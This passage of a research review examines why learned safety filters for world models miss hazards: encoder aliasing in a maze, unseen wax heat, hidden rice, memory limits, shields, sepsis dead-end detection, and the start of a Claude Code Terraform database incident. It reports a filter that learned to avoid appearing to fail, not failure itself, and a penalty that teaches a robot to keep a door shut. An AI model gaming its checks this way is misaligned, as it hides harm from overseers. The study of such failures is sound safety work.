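The filter on the planner's embedding separated none of the pairs. It refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The embeddings of a pair's two scenes were typically about 80,000 times closer together than those of hazard scenes from different pairs. They differed slightly, but the classifier's scores for the two scenes never differed by more than 0.00016. Joint training separated 10% of the pairs, and the separate encoder separated 86%. The camera recorded the block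 in every scene, so the failure of the filter on the planner's embedding is a case of encoder aliasing.

The researchers then let the planner steer the ball with each filter in 150 episodes. In 109 of these, the block did not cut off the goal. Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of those goals, but it touched a wall in 37% of all episodes and the block in 11%. The filter on the planner's embedding reduced these rates to 1% and 3%, largely by stopping the ball. With this filter, the ball neither touched anything nor reached the goal within 60 actions in 61% of the episodes with a reachable goal.

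With the separate safety encoder, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter and touched the block in 1% of episodes. It touched a wall in 6%, more than with either of the other filters. Judged only on wall collisions, this encoder would rank last of the three, although it was the only one that reliably kept the block. Part of the difference may come from the classifier, because the safety encoder's filter used the classifier trained with that encoder, while the others used the common type. The planner's embedding and the jointly trained one also come from a single training run each.

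### Why the block disappeared

The maze's world model learned by predicting its next embedding and reconstructing the agent's actions, the remedy that Toso and colleagues proposed for lost unstable modes. Their guarantee covers whatever the actions can move. A push moves the ball but never the block, and the model can usually reconstruct the push from the ball's movement alone.

Training on prediction put some pressure on the encoder to retain information about the block, because a ball that runs into it stops short, but this pressure was evidently too weak. Mootz and colleagues did not retrain the model with a different objective, so the role of action reconstruction is an inference, although the theory supports it.

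*CF-JEPA* (2026), a related design, uses action reconstruction to divide an embedding into a part the agent controls and a part it doesn't. It explicitly states the underlying assumption that the uncontrolled part never affects the controlled one. The paper notes that this assumption would fail for a robot working beside a person. It would also fail in the maze, because the block limits where the ball can go even though the ball cannot move it.

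With a different objective, a model can instead lose the object that the agent moves. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained a model on scenes with a white ball that bounces around by itself and a red ball that the agent pushes. Training combined prediction with SIGReg, the penalty that prevents collapse. Distances between embeddings had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in the white ball's position and almost zero with changes in the red ball's. The planner chooses actions by comparing these distances, and it got the red ball to its target in 1.1% of attempts. The near-zero correlation shows that the distances did not reflect the red ball's position, but the embeddings may still have contained some information about it.

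Zhu and colleagues fixed this within joint training by adding a network that had to recover each ball's position and size from the embedding. The success rate rose to 92.4%, although the embedding's correlation with the white ball's position fell from 0.42 to 0.33.

Joint training can therefore work, so its failure in the maze is harder to explain. One likely reason is that safety labels carry less information than position labels. A position label describes the object in every frame, while a safety label is a single yes or no. The encoder also receives the ball's position and velocity directly, and these are enough to predict many of the hazards at the walls, so keeping the block in the representation improves only the remaining predictions. The weight of the labels in the training loss may also matter. Neither study compared the two kinds of label on the same task, and position labels require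 someone to list the important objects first.

### Wax that the camera cannot measure

To the extent that the information missing in the experiments by Kim and colleagues was never in the image, a separate encoder would not have helped. Their study, first published in 2025 and since revised, distinguishes two problems. In an *estimation gap*, the observations do not show whether the robot is currently violating a safety constraint. In a *prediction gap*, the observations show a violation once it happens, but cannot be used to predict it.

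The wax task tests the estimation gap. The researchers trained world models on 180 recordings of the arm lifting the pan from the hotplate. One model received only colour images, and another received colour and infrared. In the test, the robot's default policy was to leave the pan on the heat, so the safety filter had to override it and lift the pan. The filter with both cameras did so in all 20 trials, while the filter with only the colour camera failed in 17 of 20.

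The colour-only filter often intervened well before the wax overheated, but the action it substituted left the pan where it was, so late intervention alone does not explain the failures. Errors in the world model's forecasts may explain why the filter did not lift the pan. Looking 16 steps ahead, the colour-only model wrongly predicted overheating in 15% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with both cameras. It also predicted failure for one recorded lift that was safe. If the predicted outcome is equally bad whether the robot lifts the pan or leaves it, training does not teach the filter to prefer lifting.

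Kim and colleagues also built a simulation in which a vehicle must leave a hot area before it overheats. A simulated infrared camera shows the heat directly, while burns become visible in the colour image only after the vehicle has left the area. With both cameras, the filter learned to accelerate out of the area. With only the colour camera, it learned to stop inside the area, where the vehicle overheated but never appeared burnt. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), the original version of the study, described this as avoiding the sight of failure instead of failure itself. This resembles the hypothetical robot that learns to break vases only behind the cupboard door.

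### Measuring what an observation reveals

To quantify the gap, Kim and colleagues estimated the normalised mutual information

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}$$

where $X$ is the observation, $Y$ is the safe-or-unsafe label and $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the observation. The result is 0 if the observation reveals nothing about safety and 1 if it settles the matter. They trained a linear classifier on the encoder's output and used its error to calculate a lower bound. For the wax, the bound was 0.221 with colour images and 0.801 with infrared.

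Ordinary accuracy differed much less, 87% against 97%. A nearly useless classifier can have high accuracy when most of the data are safe. In the wax forecasts, for example, only about 10% of outcomes were unsafe, so a program that always answered "safe" would be right about 90% of the time.

The measure is computed from embeddings, so a low value could mean either that the camera recorded no visible signs of heat or that the encoder ignored them. Some of the colour-only failure could therefore be encoder aliasing. A linear classifier may also miss information that a more flexible one could use.

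### Training with a thermal camera, running without one

Fitting an infrared camera to every robot would close the estimation gap but might be impractical. Kim and colleagues tried using one only during training. Their third world model received only colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image, so it learned from temperature data it would not have after training.

The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but its timing was less impressive. The researchers measured temperature by the brightness of the wax in the infrared image, with failure at 0.75. The filter with both cameras intervened at an average of 0.695, just below the limit, with a standard deviation of 0.073. The filter with thermal training but only a colour camera intervened at an average of 0.522, with a standard deviation of 0.208. In a kitchen, it would take many pans off the heat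 too early.

Thermal training did not seem to make temperature easier to read from a colour image. The new encoder's normalised information was 0.15, no better than before. But the forecasts' F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.899 to 0.943, compared with 0.986 for the model with both cameras. The model had probably learned that lifting a pan makes overheating less likely whatever its temperature, without learning how hot the particular pan was. Kim and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effect of a better embedding from that of better prediction.

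The researchers also used the safety labels to train the wax world models, by passing the classifier's error back through the whole model. This joint design had changed little in the maze, and it didn't prevent the 85% failure rate with only a colour camera either.

### A bottle that may be empty

The rice task tests the prediction gap. The arm tilts an opaque bottle over a plate, and spilling more than five grains counts as a failure. The dataset contains 650 recorded movements, half of them with an empty bottle. A colour camera shows a spill clearly, with normalised information of 0.962, but it does not show beforehand whether the bottle contains rice. The world model used only the last three time steps, so it could not use an earlier view of someone filling the bottle.

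In 50 trials with a full bottle, the robot carried out movements that ended in a spill. For more than half of these movements, the camera-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the robot's finger made such a low prediction only once.

The information measure would not have shown that the touch sensor was useful. Adding touch to the camera raised the measure only from 0.962 to 0.968, because it concerns whether a spill is happening now, which the camera already shows. Touch helped with forecasting, so Kim and colleagues use a second test for prediction gaps, which compares the model's forecasts with what happened.

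They addressed this with conformal calibration, the method Mootz and colleagues later used in the maze. They used the 50 spills to set the highest forecast risk at which the robot could still pour, aiming to allow at most 12% of the movements that would cause a spill. The threshold was 24% for the model with touch, but only 2% for the camera-only model, because it had forecast such low risks for real spills. They then ran 50 new trials with each model and each kind of bottle.

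| Bottle | Robot poured, camera only | Robot poured, camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 14% | 14% |
| Empty | 18% | 60% |

Calibration made the two models about equally safe with a full bottle, and both came close to the 12% target. With an empty bottle, where pouring does no harm, the camera-only robot needlessly refused to pour in 41 of 50 trials, and the robot with touch did so in 20.

The camera-only robot distinguished little between the bottles, pouring in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle and 9 of 50 with an empty one (first column). Calibration changed how often it poured, but no threshold could supply information about the contents.

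### Hazards someone had labelled beforehand

These results come from one maze with one world model, and from one robot arm with two tasks and a companion simulation. The researchers controlled what the sensors revealed in each setting. This makes the causes easier to identify, but the experiments do not estimate how often a household robot's encoder would merge a safe state with a dangerous one.

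Each study also began with a definition of failure, such as a touch, a temperature of 72°C or more than five grains of rice. The safety encoder learned from such labels, the infrared camera was useful because someone had realised that heat mattered, and calibration needs recorded failures. Calibrating to a limit of 2% requires at least 49 of them. That many are easy to collect with rice, which can be swept up, but few owners would let a robot break 49 vases. A simulator could supply the failures instead, but only if someone had anticipated them and made its vases breakable.

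Calibration also assumes that new hazards resemble the recorded ones. In the maze, the recorded hazards came from random pushes, but the planner chooses its pushes to reach a goal. Mootz and colleagues do not extend the guarantee to planned actions, which they leave for future work.

None of these experiments tested an estimator of reversibility, and aliasing may well affect one differently. A calibrated filter has labels from outside the embedding. When safe and dangerous states share an embedding, the labels still record the accidents that happen there, and a strict limit makes the filter refuse both, so its typical error is to refuse harmless actions. A precedence estimator has no such labels and can only infer that a change is permanent from the earlier embedding not coming back. If the states before and after the change share an embedding, that evidence is lost, so the estimator's typical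 error is to approve harmful actions.

The scene-pair test could check this directly with few changes. Researchers would render the same glass-fronted cupboard with a whole vase and with a broken one, then compare the two embeddings and compute the reversibility score for the step between them. A score near 0.5 would show that the encoder had discarded the information that the vase had broken.

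## Whether memory of earlier observations can keep track of a loss

The encoders in these experiments received only two successive images in the maze and three time steps in the rice task. A longer memory is a natural way to address the aliasing problem, since a record of the second when the shards were visible would distinguish a broken vase from a whole one. This works only if the earlier observations contain some trace of the loss and the memory keeps it.

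### Updating a belief

The exact way to use a history is to maintain a belief state, which gives each state a probability. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o$, the belief $b$ becomes

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o\mid s')\,\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)}$$

The sum gives the probability that the action led to each state $s'$, based on the probability $P$ of each change of state. Multiplying by $O(o\mid s')$ gives more weight to states in which the new observation was likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

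Suppose the robot's arm blocks the camera during the errand, so the only possible evidence is a sound. The robot breaks the vase on one errand in 100. The microphone picks up a crashing sound in 90% of those errands and in 5% of the others, for example when a pan lid falls.

| | Vase broken | Vase whole |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before any sound | 1% | 99% |
| Chance of a crash sound | 90% | 5% |
| Product of the two | 0.9% | 4.95% |
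| Belief after a crash sound | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| Belief after silence | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Even after the sound of a crash, the vase is probably whole, because breakages are so rare. The door then stays shut for an hour. Every image of the shut door is equally likely whether the vase is whole or broken, so the probability of a broken vase stays at 15.4%. An embedding of the current image alone would contain nothing about the sound.

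If the breakage makes no sound and leaves no other signal, every observation is equally likely whether or not the vase broke, so the belief that it broke stays at its prior of 1%. This is the earlier impossibility result in terms of probability.

The belief can still rise without evidence, because each new errand adds risk. After 50 errands with a 1% risk each and no evidence either way, the chance that the vase is broken is about 39%. This estimate is useful for deciding when to check, but someone has to supply the 1%, because a model can't learn how often breakages happen if it learns only from recordings in which they leave no trace.

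### What training gives a memory reason to keep

Exact updating requires a list of all states and their probabilities, which nobody has for camera images. World models such as Dreamer learn a substitute, as Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*. At each step, a recurrent network computes a new memory from the previous memory, the latest embedding and the latest action. Training shapes this memory by reducing errors in predicting the image, the reward and whether the episode continues.

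The memory therefore approximates a belief only about things that affect later predictions. If the robot never reopens the cupboard, forgetting the crash does not make predictions worse. If it reopens the cupboard in one training sequence out of 50, remembering whether the vase broke removes at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty in that sequence, or 0.0016 bits per sequence on average. A network with limited capacity can store many other things that would improve its predictions more.

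The length of the training sequences also limits what the memory can learn to track. In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) trained DreamerV2 on sequences of 48 steps, which last 12 seconds at their rate of four steps per second. The standard version starts each sequence with an empty memory. If the robot reopens the cupboard a minute later, the two views fall in different sequences, so the model is never trained to connect them.

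### Remembering a maze

Pasukonis and colleagues built Memory Maze to test how much an agent remembers. The agent moves through a randomly generated maze, which it sees in first person, and the colour of the image's border shows which object it must find next. It scores a point for each object it reaches. Since the layout stays the same for the whole episode, an agent that remembers where things are can take the shortest route.

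| Player | 9×9 maze | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| Dreamer, memory emptied for each training sequence | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer, memory carried over between sequences | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| The same, also trained to predict object locations | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |

In the last row, the extra training signal raised the score in the 13×13 maze by about three quarters, so the world model could store more about the objects than its usual loss trained it to.

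A second experiment supports the same conclusion without using rewards. Pasukonis and colleagues trained a recurrent model on recordings from the smallest maze, then trained a separate network to predict the objects' locations from the model's memory. The mean squared error was 7.8, compared with 17.2 for a model with no memory. When they used the location error to train the whole model, the same architecture had an error of 0.3.

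Samsami and colleagues improved the memory by replacing Dreamer's recurrent network with a state-space model, a type of network that handles long sequences well. Their agent, Recall to Imagine, beat the human score in all but the largest maze, though with up to four times as much training as the agents in the table. In simpler tests, where an agent has to act on something it observed at the start, DreamerV3 handled gaps of up to about 30 steps and Recall to Imagine up to about 100, which is ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second.

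These tests measure whether an agent remembers facts that stay true and help it earn points. Nothing in the maze breaks, and an agent could forget anything irrelevant to its score without being penalized.

### Objects that leave the view

Tests of *object permanence*, the understanding that things continue to exist out of sight, are closer to the cupboard example. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,416 videos in which something passes out of view and then either behaves normally or does something impossible, such as vanishing or changing shape. Chance is 50%, and people judged 96.4% of the main set correctly. V-JEPA 2, the successor to the video encoder V-JEPA, scored 57.5%, and the best multimodal language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%. V-JEPA had scored 98.3% on an older and simpler version of the test. Bordes and colleagues suggest that the heavier demand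 on short-term memory is one reason for the drop.

Those scores are for 2025 models, but later work on similar encoders reports similar figures. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports that a linear classifier on V-JEPA 2's embeddings separates possible from impossible events about 58% of the time. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), every video-generation model and encoder tested scored between roughly 55% and 68%.

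Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, found where V-JEPA 2 loses a hidden object. They withheld the strip of the image that a moving ball was crossing and had the predictor fill in its embedding. They then checked whether the result was closer to the embedding of a scene with the ball or without it. For the mid-sized model, the prediction was closer to the embedding with the ball in 92% of scenes at first and in none 0.27 seconds later. When the ball was stationary, the prediction was closer to the embedding with the ball in 41% of scenes on average, whereas copying the last view would have achieved about 97%.

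In another test, an opaque box closed over the ball and moved away. For the next 3.5 seconds, a classifier could determine with 91% to 100% accuracy whether the ball was inside, using the encoder's embedding of the box. But half a second after the box closed, the predictor's output showed the ball in only 2% of scenes, so the predictor barely used the information that the encoder had kept. This matters for latent safety filters, which evaluate an action using the embedding predicted to follow it.

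After only 3,000 steps of retraining on rendered boxes, the predictor placed the ball in the box every time. But object permanence and noticing a loss are different skills, and training for one can damage the other. When the final frames showed that a ball had gone, the retrained predictor still favoured the ball being present in most scenes for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap.

The problem is clearer in a test by Xie and Alanwar, who added a coin to videos of a real open palm that then closed. A predictor trained on clips with and without a coin learned to predict a coin in any hand that had held one, even when the coin had visibly gone before the hand closed. A robot using such a predictor could record a whole vase, then the shards, then a closed door, and still predict a whole vase. Training the encoder as well, and including clips in which the coin was removed, fixed this error on eight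 held-out events.

Larger training sets for object permanence are now available, including the 1.5 million samples released with *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). However, benchmark scores may not show what models learn from such training. The training with boxes raised V-JEPA 2's score on the older IntPhys test from 84.2% to 93.3%, but similar training without boxes raised it just as much.

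Models that generate video have trouble with changes that happen off camera. In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models generate 9,600 videos in which an event begins and the camera turns away, then later turns back. When a prompt described a cat jumping onto a bed, for instance, the cat was often still on the floor when the camera returned. The failures were concentrated in changes of condition, which would include a vase breaking, and fewer were in changes of place. Larger size did not help, and one model family's score for the state of returning objects fell from 0.66 to 0.62 as the model grew from 1.3 billion to 14 billion parameters.

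Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test of ten models in *MemoBench*. The best model scored 0.582 out of 1 on whether a recognisable object reappears. Another model scored 0.330 partly because it hardly moved the camera, so the object never left view. The score would also miss some losses, since a model could still get credit for bringing back a whole vase in place of a broken one.

Lin (2026) argues in *Persistent Computational State* that some of the forgetting usually blamed on models comes from the software that runs them. This software often deletes a model's internal state between requests on the assumption that the state can be recomputed later, which Lin argues is false for an important class of models. Forgetting caused this way would be comparatively easy to fix.

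Another remedy is to store facts outside the network. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) describes an agent that plays a card-matching game and keeps a table of the cards it has seen. Its policy did better when imagined practice games kept those cards fixed than when they drew new ones. *WorldRuler* (2026) keeps the states of objects in a program with explicit rules, partly because visual history does not always reveal an unobserved state. Stored facts don't fade, but a designer has to choose which facts to store, and these must include whether the vase is whole.

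### Planning for every state that fits the history

A cautious planner can ignore the probabilities and prepare for every state that the history allows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) does this with a *shield*, a program that blocks unsafe actions. The shield tracks the *belief support*, the set of all states with a probability above zero. A set is *winning* if some policy, starting from any state in the set, is certain to avoid bad states and reach the goal. The shield allows an action only if every belief support that could result is winning.

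The shield needs a list of the possible changes of state, but not their probabilities. For the rule "never enter a bad state", the list may include impossible changes as long as it includes every possible one. In six grid worlds, an unshielded learning agent broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and the shielded agent never broke it. Giving the agent the belief support without the shield did not make it safe, because the belief support lists where the agent might be but not which actions lead to harm.

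This certainty takes a lot of computation. Finding a winning policy is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Finding the policy with the highest expected reward is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can do it for every case. Carr and colleagues computed a shield in 2 seconds for a world with 37 states and in 167 seconds for one with 5,976. By comparison, a kitchen described by only twenty yes-or-no facts has about a million states.

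The cupboard example also shows how strict the method is. If "vase broken" is a bad state and there is a 1% chance that the vase was broken from the start, no policy is winning. The designer would have to define the bad state as the robot breaking the vase instead. The shield would then forbid every movement that might do so, even one that breaks a vase once in a million attempts. The crash sound would make no difference, because both states remain possible with or without it.

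### Extra information during training

Learned methods avoid listing the states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* presents a model that learns from images to predict rewards and safety violations. The method also uses a *safety critic* to train a safe policy. Training the model to predict violations favors representations that retain information about what leads to them, but only for violations that someone has defined and can measure during training.

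In *PIGDreamer*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) add *privileged information*, meaning facts that a simulator provides during training but the robot lacks afterwards. They train two world models together, one on camera images and the other on the simulator's underlying state. An extra training objective moves the camera model's memory closer to a version that includes the privileged facts. The networks that estimate future rewards and costs also receive those facts. After training, the robot uses only the camera model and the policy.

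In simulated driving and navigation tasks, the agent's safety costs fell almost to zero. On one benchmark, Huang and colleagues report a 136% improvement over other ways of using privileged information. Training took 28% longer than for a similar agent without it. Most of the benefit disappeared when they removed the training loss that aligns the two memories, so the gain came mainly from what the camera model learned to represent, as it may have with the thermal camera in the wax experiment. Privileged information did not help in every task.

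Huang and colleagues also argue that agents without privileged information underestimate risk, but their proof doesn't establish this for an agent that tries to avoid harm. The proof shows that a belief is worth at least as much when the agent will learn the true state as when it won't, which is correct for rewards. They then apply the same equation to costs, which amounts to assuming that the agent chooses the action with the highest cost. A cautious agent chooses the action with the lowest cost. This reverses the inequality, because knowing the state helps the agent avoid harm.

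### Opening the cupboard to look

The robot can also act to get the missing observation, which researchers call *active sensing*. Two of Carr and colleagues' grid worlds include it. In one, the agent can test a rock from the next square before deciding whether to collect it. In the other, a faster robot chases the agent, which can use a turn to scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point the shield blocked two of the agent's moves, and the agent scanned.

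The robot should look in the cupboard only if it believes a breakage is likely enough. Suppose opening the cupboard loses 1 point because of the time it takes, and undiscovered shards lose 20 points on average because someone may reach in and get cut. Looking is then worthwhile if the chance of a breakage is above 5%. After a crash sound the chance is 15.4%, so looking loses 1 point but saves about 3 on average. After silence the chance is 0.1%, so looking isn't worthwhile. For a robot without a microphone, the chance would pass 5% after six errands, so it should check then. Checking can't restore the vase, but it limits further harm.

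Looking also improves the training data. If the robot often reopens the cupboard, remembering the breakage helps the world model predict the next image. A precedence estimator would get views of the open cupboard in which the whole vase always comes before the broken one.

A badly designed penalty can discourage the robot from looking. If the robot loses 5 points for each breakage that an estimator detects, opening the cupboard after a crash lowers its score by 0.77 points on average, so it learns to leave the door shut. A penalty of 5 times the *believed* chance of a breakage avoids this. That chance is 15.4% after the crash, so the robot loses 0.77 points before it looks. Looking changes the penalty to 5 with a probability of 15.4% and to 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.77.

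### A history never repeats

Memory makes reversibility hard to estimate, much as a time stamp in the image does. A full history gets longer at every step, so an estimator that counted returns to the same history would give every action a score of 0.

A learned memory has a similar problem even though its size is fixed. In Memory Maze, the walls never move, but the memory's map of them becomes more complete as the agent explores. A precedence classifier could order two moments by how complete the map is, and would then treat harmless exploration as irreversible. The return inequality is also no longer guaranteed, because the same state can have different embeddings, so the estimate can be too low as well as too high.

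One solution is to compare only selected features of the memory, such as whether the vase is whole. Another is to check whether the robot's belief returns to its earlier level. Suppose the robot counts an errand as undone once it is at least 99% sure that the vase is whole. After a crash sound, it is only 84.6% sure. If it opens the door, it has an 84.6% chance of finding the vase whole, so the errand's score is 0.846, which equals the chance that nothing broke. If it can't open the door, the errand gets a cautious score of 0. But if breakages leave no signal, the robot stays 99% sure throughout, and the errand scores 1 even in the run where the vase broke.

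## Evidence from hospital records and incidents with software agents

Researchers who build a maze know where the block is, so they can count a filter's mistakes. Nobody has a full account of the state of a hospital patient or a company's computer system, but the losses in these settings are real.

The most detailed case concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines *dead ends* as patient states from which death follows whatever treatment doctors give. The study looked for these states in the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis at a Boston hospital, of whom 1,881 died.

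### A patient as 64 numbers

The records contain 44 variables, including age, heart rate, blood pressure and creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. The researchers averaged each variable over four-hour windows. Hospital staff don't measure every variable that often, so the researchers filled gaps with values from the most similar records, or with the average of all patients where that was impossible. They sorted treatments into 25 combinations of five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

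At each step, a recurrent network takes the patient's latest variables and previous treatment and updates an embedding of 64 numbers. It is trained to help a second network predict the next window's 44 variables, which all count equally. The recurrent network doesn't have to predict who will die, but two of every 64 training examples are the last recorded steps of patients who died.

Some differences between patients are lost before the data reaches the encoder. With evenly spaced readings, a ten-minute fall in blood pressure from 77 to 45 lowers the four-hour average by only 1.3. Filling in a missing blood test with the result from a patient who looked similar in other ways can also erase a real difference. The encoder's memory helps only if an earlier test revealed the damage. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) also uses recurrent patient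 representations to handle partial observability, in a larger set of 47,144 stays, and the same limit applies.

### The lowest achievable chance of death

Two more networks estimate each patient's prospects from the embedding. One learns from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, and the other from a reward of +1 for recovery. If $Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the best achievable value of the first reward after treatment $a$ in state $s$, then

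$$-Q_D^*(s,a) = p_{\text{end}} + p_{\text{now}} + p_{\text{later}}$$

Here $p_{\text{end}}$ is the chance that the treatment leads to a dead end, $p_{\text{now}}$ is the chance of immediate death, and $p_{\text{later}}$ is the chance that the patient avoids both but still dies later, despite the best possible care. The sum is the lowest achievable chance of death after that treatment. Fatemi and colleagues prove that it equals 1 for every treatment if and only if the patient is already in a dead end.

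The proof is about states, but the networks take embeddings as input. If a patient who can be saved and one who can't share an embedding, both get the same estimate, which is above −1, the value for certain death. An embedding would get a value of −1 only if every state mapped to it were a dead end.

In practice, Fatemi and colleagues used much looser thresholds, chosen to keep both kinds of error low. A red flag requires an estimated chance of death of at least 25% and an estimated chance of recovery of at most 75%. For a yellow flag, the limits are 15% and 85%. They also judged each state by the median estimate across the 25 treatments instead of the best one, because the highest estimate is the most likely to be wrong. A red flag therefore means only that a typical treatment looks dangerous, and some treatments may still help. The researchers warn against reading red flags as exact dead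 ends.

### How many patients, and how early

The table shows the share of test-set patients with a red flag on either their state or the treatment they received. The hours count back from the end of the record, which is death or discharge from intensive care.

| Hours before end of record | State flagged, died | State flagged, survived | Treatment flagged, died | Treatment flagged, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
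| 72 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 20.1% | 0.5% |

The embeddings clearly contain information about who is dying, but 78% of the patients who died had no red flag on their state four hours before death. The records can't show how many of these patients had no flag because of merged states, how many because of poor learning, and how many because their deaths were still avoidable at that point.

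The low rates for survivors are partly due to timing. Four hours before discharge, most survivors are well, but a doctor at the bedside doesn't know which patients are about to go home. Another analysis better shows what a flag would mean to that doctor. The researchers selected patients whose first flag, red or yellow, came at least 24 hours into the record and at least 16 hours before its end. Of these 151 patients, 77 survived. The selection leaves out late flags, which are probably more reliable, but a first flag in mid-stay was evidently far from proof that a patient had reached a dead end.

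The definition of death covers patients who died within 48 hours of their last recorded observation, including those whose families or doctors had stopped treatment. Some of these "dead ends" may therefore reflect a decision that further treatment was hopeless, rather than treatment being unable to work.

### Judging by the worst cases

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) introduced a more cautious version called DistDeD. It estimates the full distribution of outcomes for each treatment and averages the worst fraction $\alpha$. The method was tested on 6,188 patients from a newer database, using hourly windows and a marker showing which values were measured and which were missing.

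DistDeD raised warnings about 10 hours earlier on average than the original method. It also flagged survivors earlier by a similar margin, so part of the gain comes from warning more readily. A fairer measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient who died gets a higher risk score than a random survivor, with 0.5 being the result of guessing.

| | Average outcome | Worst outcomes |
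|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| With the penalty | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The penalty lowers the estimated value of treatments that are rare in the data. Adding it to the original method produced most of the improvement without using worst cases.

A short calculation suggests why. The outcome is either death (−1) or survival (0), so a patient with a chance of death $p$ has an exact worst-case score of

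$$-\min\left(1,\ \frac{p}{\alpha}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a 5% chance of death gives a score of −0.5 and any chance above 10% gives −1. The score depends only on the chance of death, $p$, so perfect networks would rank patients in the same order with or without a focus on the worst cases, apart from ties at −1. That focus can compensate for badly learned estimates, but if two patients share an embedding, it flags both earlier and can't separate them.

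### Patients who look alike in the record

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but 200 have unmeasured organ damage and will die whatever the treatment, while the other 800 will survive. The record merges these two states, so the best estimate from it is their average, a 20% chance of death for every patient. All 1,000 get a yellow flag, which understates the danger to the 200 and overstates it for the rest.

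Checking the estimate against new patients would not reveal the problem, because about 20% of them would die, exactly as predicted.

A pulse oximeter, the clip on a patient's finger, sometimes shows an acceptable oxygen level when the level in the arteries is dangerously low. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* examined this "hidden hypoxemia" in five large US databases and found it more often in Asian, Black and Hispanic patients than in White patients. Patients with hidden hypoxemia had organ-dysfunction scores similar to those of other patients at the time of measurement, but later had more organ dysfunction and were more likely to die.

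This weakens one of Fatemi and colleagues' arguments. They found that survivors and non-survivors had similar organ-dysfunction scores and similar estimated values before their first flag, and concluded that the two groups were not inherently different. But we would also expect similar scores if the groups differed in something nobody had measured. Their 44 variables include several arterial blood measurements, so a recent sample might show low oxygen. Between samples, the record depends on filled-in values.

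Kidney damage can also be hidden. According to *Ten tips on how to reduce iatrogenic acute kidney injury*, injured kidney cells can release damage markers while creatinine and urine output stay normal, and this "subclinical" injury is associated with higher mortality. The sepsis records contain creatinine and urine output but not the most promising marker, NGAL. Adding NGAL might not reliably reveal the injury, because it also rises with the severity of sepsis. *Influence of severity of illness on neutrophil gelatinase-associated lipocalin performance* found that NGAL levels overlapped too much between septic patients with and without acute kidney injury to distinguish the two groups reliably.

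Hidden damage can make a harmless treatment look deadly if doctors respond to signs that aren't recorded. Suppose half the patients have unmeasured damage and a 50% chance of death, while the other half have a 10% chance. Doctors notice that the first group looks sicker and give a strong vasopressor to 80% of them, but to only 20% of the second group. Even if the drug has no effect, 42% of the patients who receive it die, compared with 18% of those who don't.

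Fatemi and colleagues' estimates began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. The researchers suggest that these treatments may have helped push patients into dead ends. The doctors may equally have been reacting to a visible decline that did not yet appear in the record. Fatemi and colleagues leave causal questions to later work, and Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about treatments.

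*medR* (2026) makes a related criticism of training on survival alone, since a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best care. Its method rewards improvements in measured physiology instead, and outperformed a policy trained on survival. However, this reward could reflect hidden damage less well than survival does, because unmeasured organ damage raises the number of deaths but may leave the measured physiology unchanged for some time.

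The dead-end estimates leave out permanent injuries in patients who survive. Leaving intensive care with permanently damaged kidneys earns the same reward of +1 as leaving in perfect health.

### A production database mistaken for a duplicate

Software agents depend on more ordinary records, such as files that list what exists on a company's servers. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes what happened in February 2026 when one of these records was wrong. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent ran Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of them in a "state file".

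Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and began to create everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. He also copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources.

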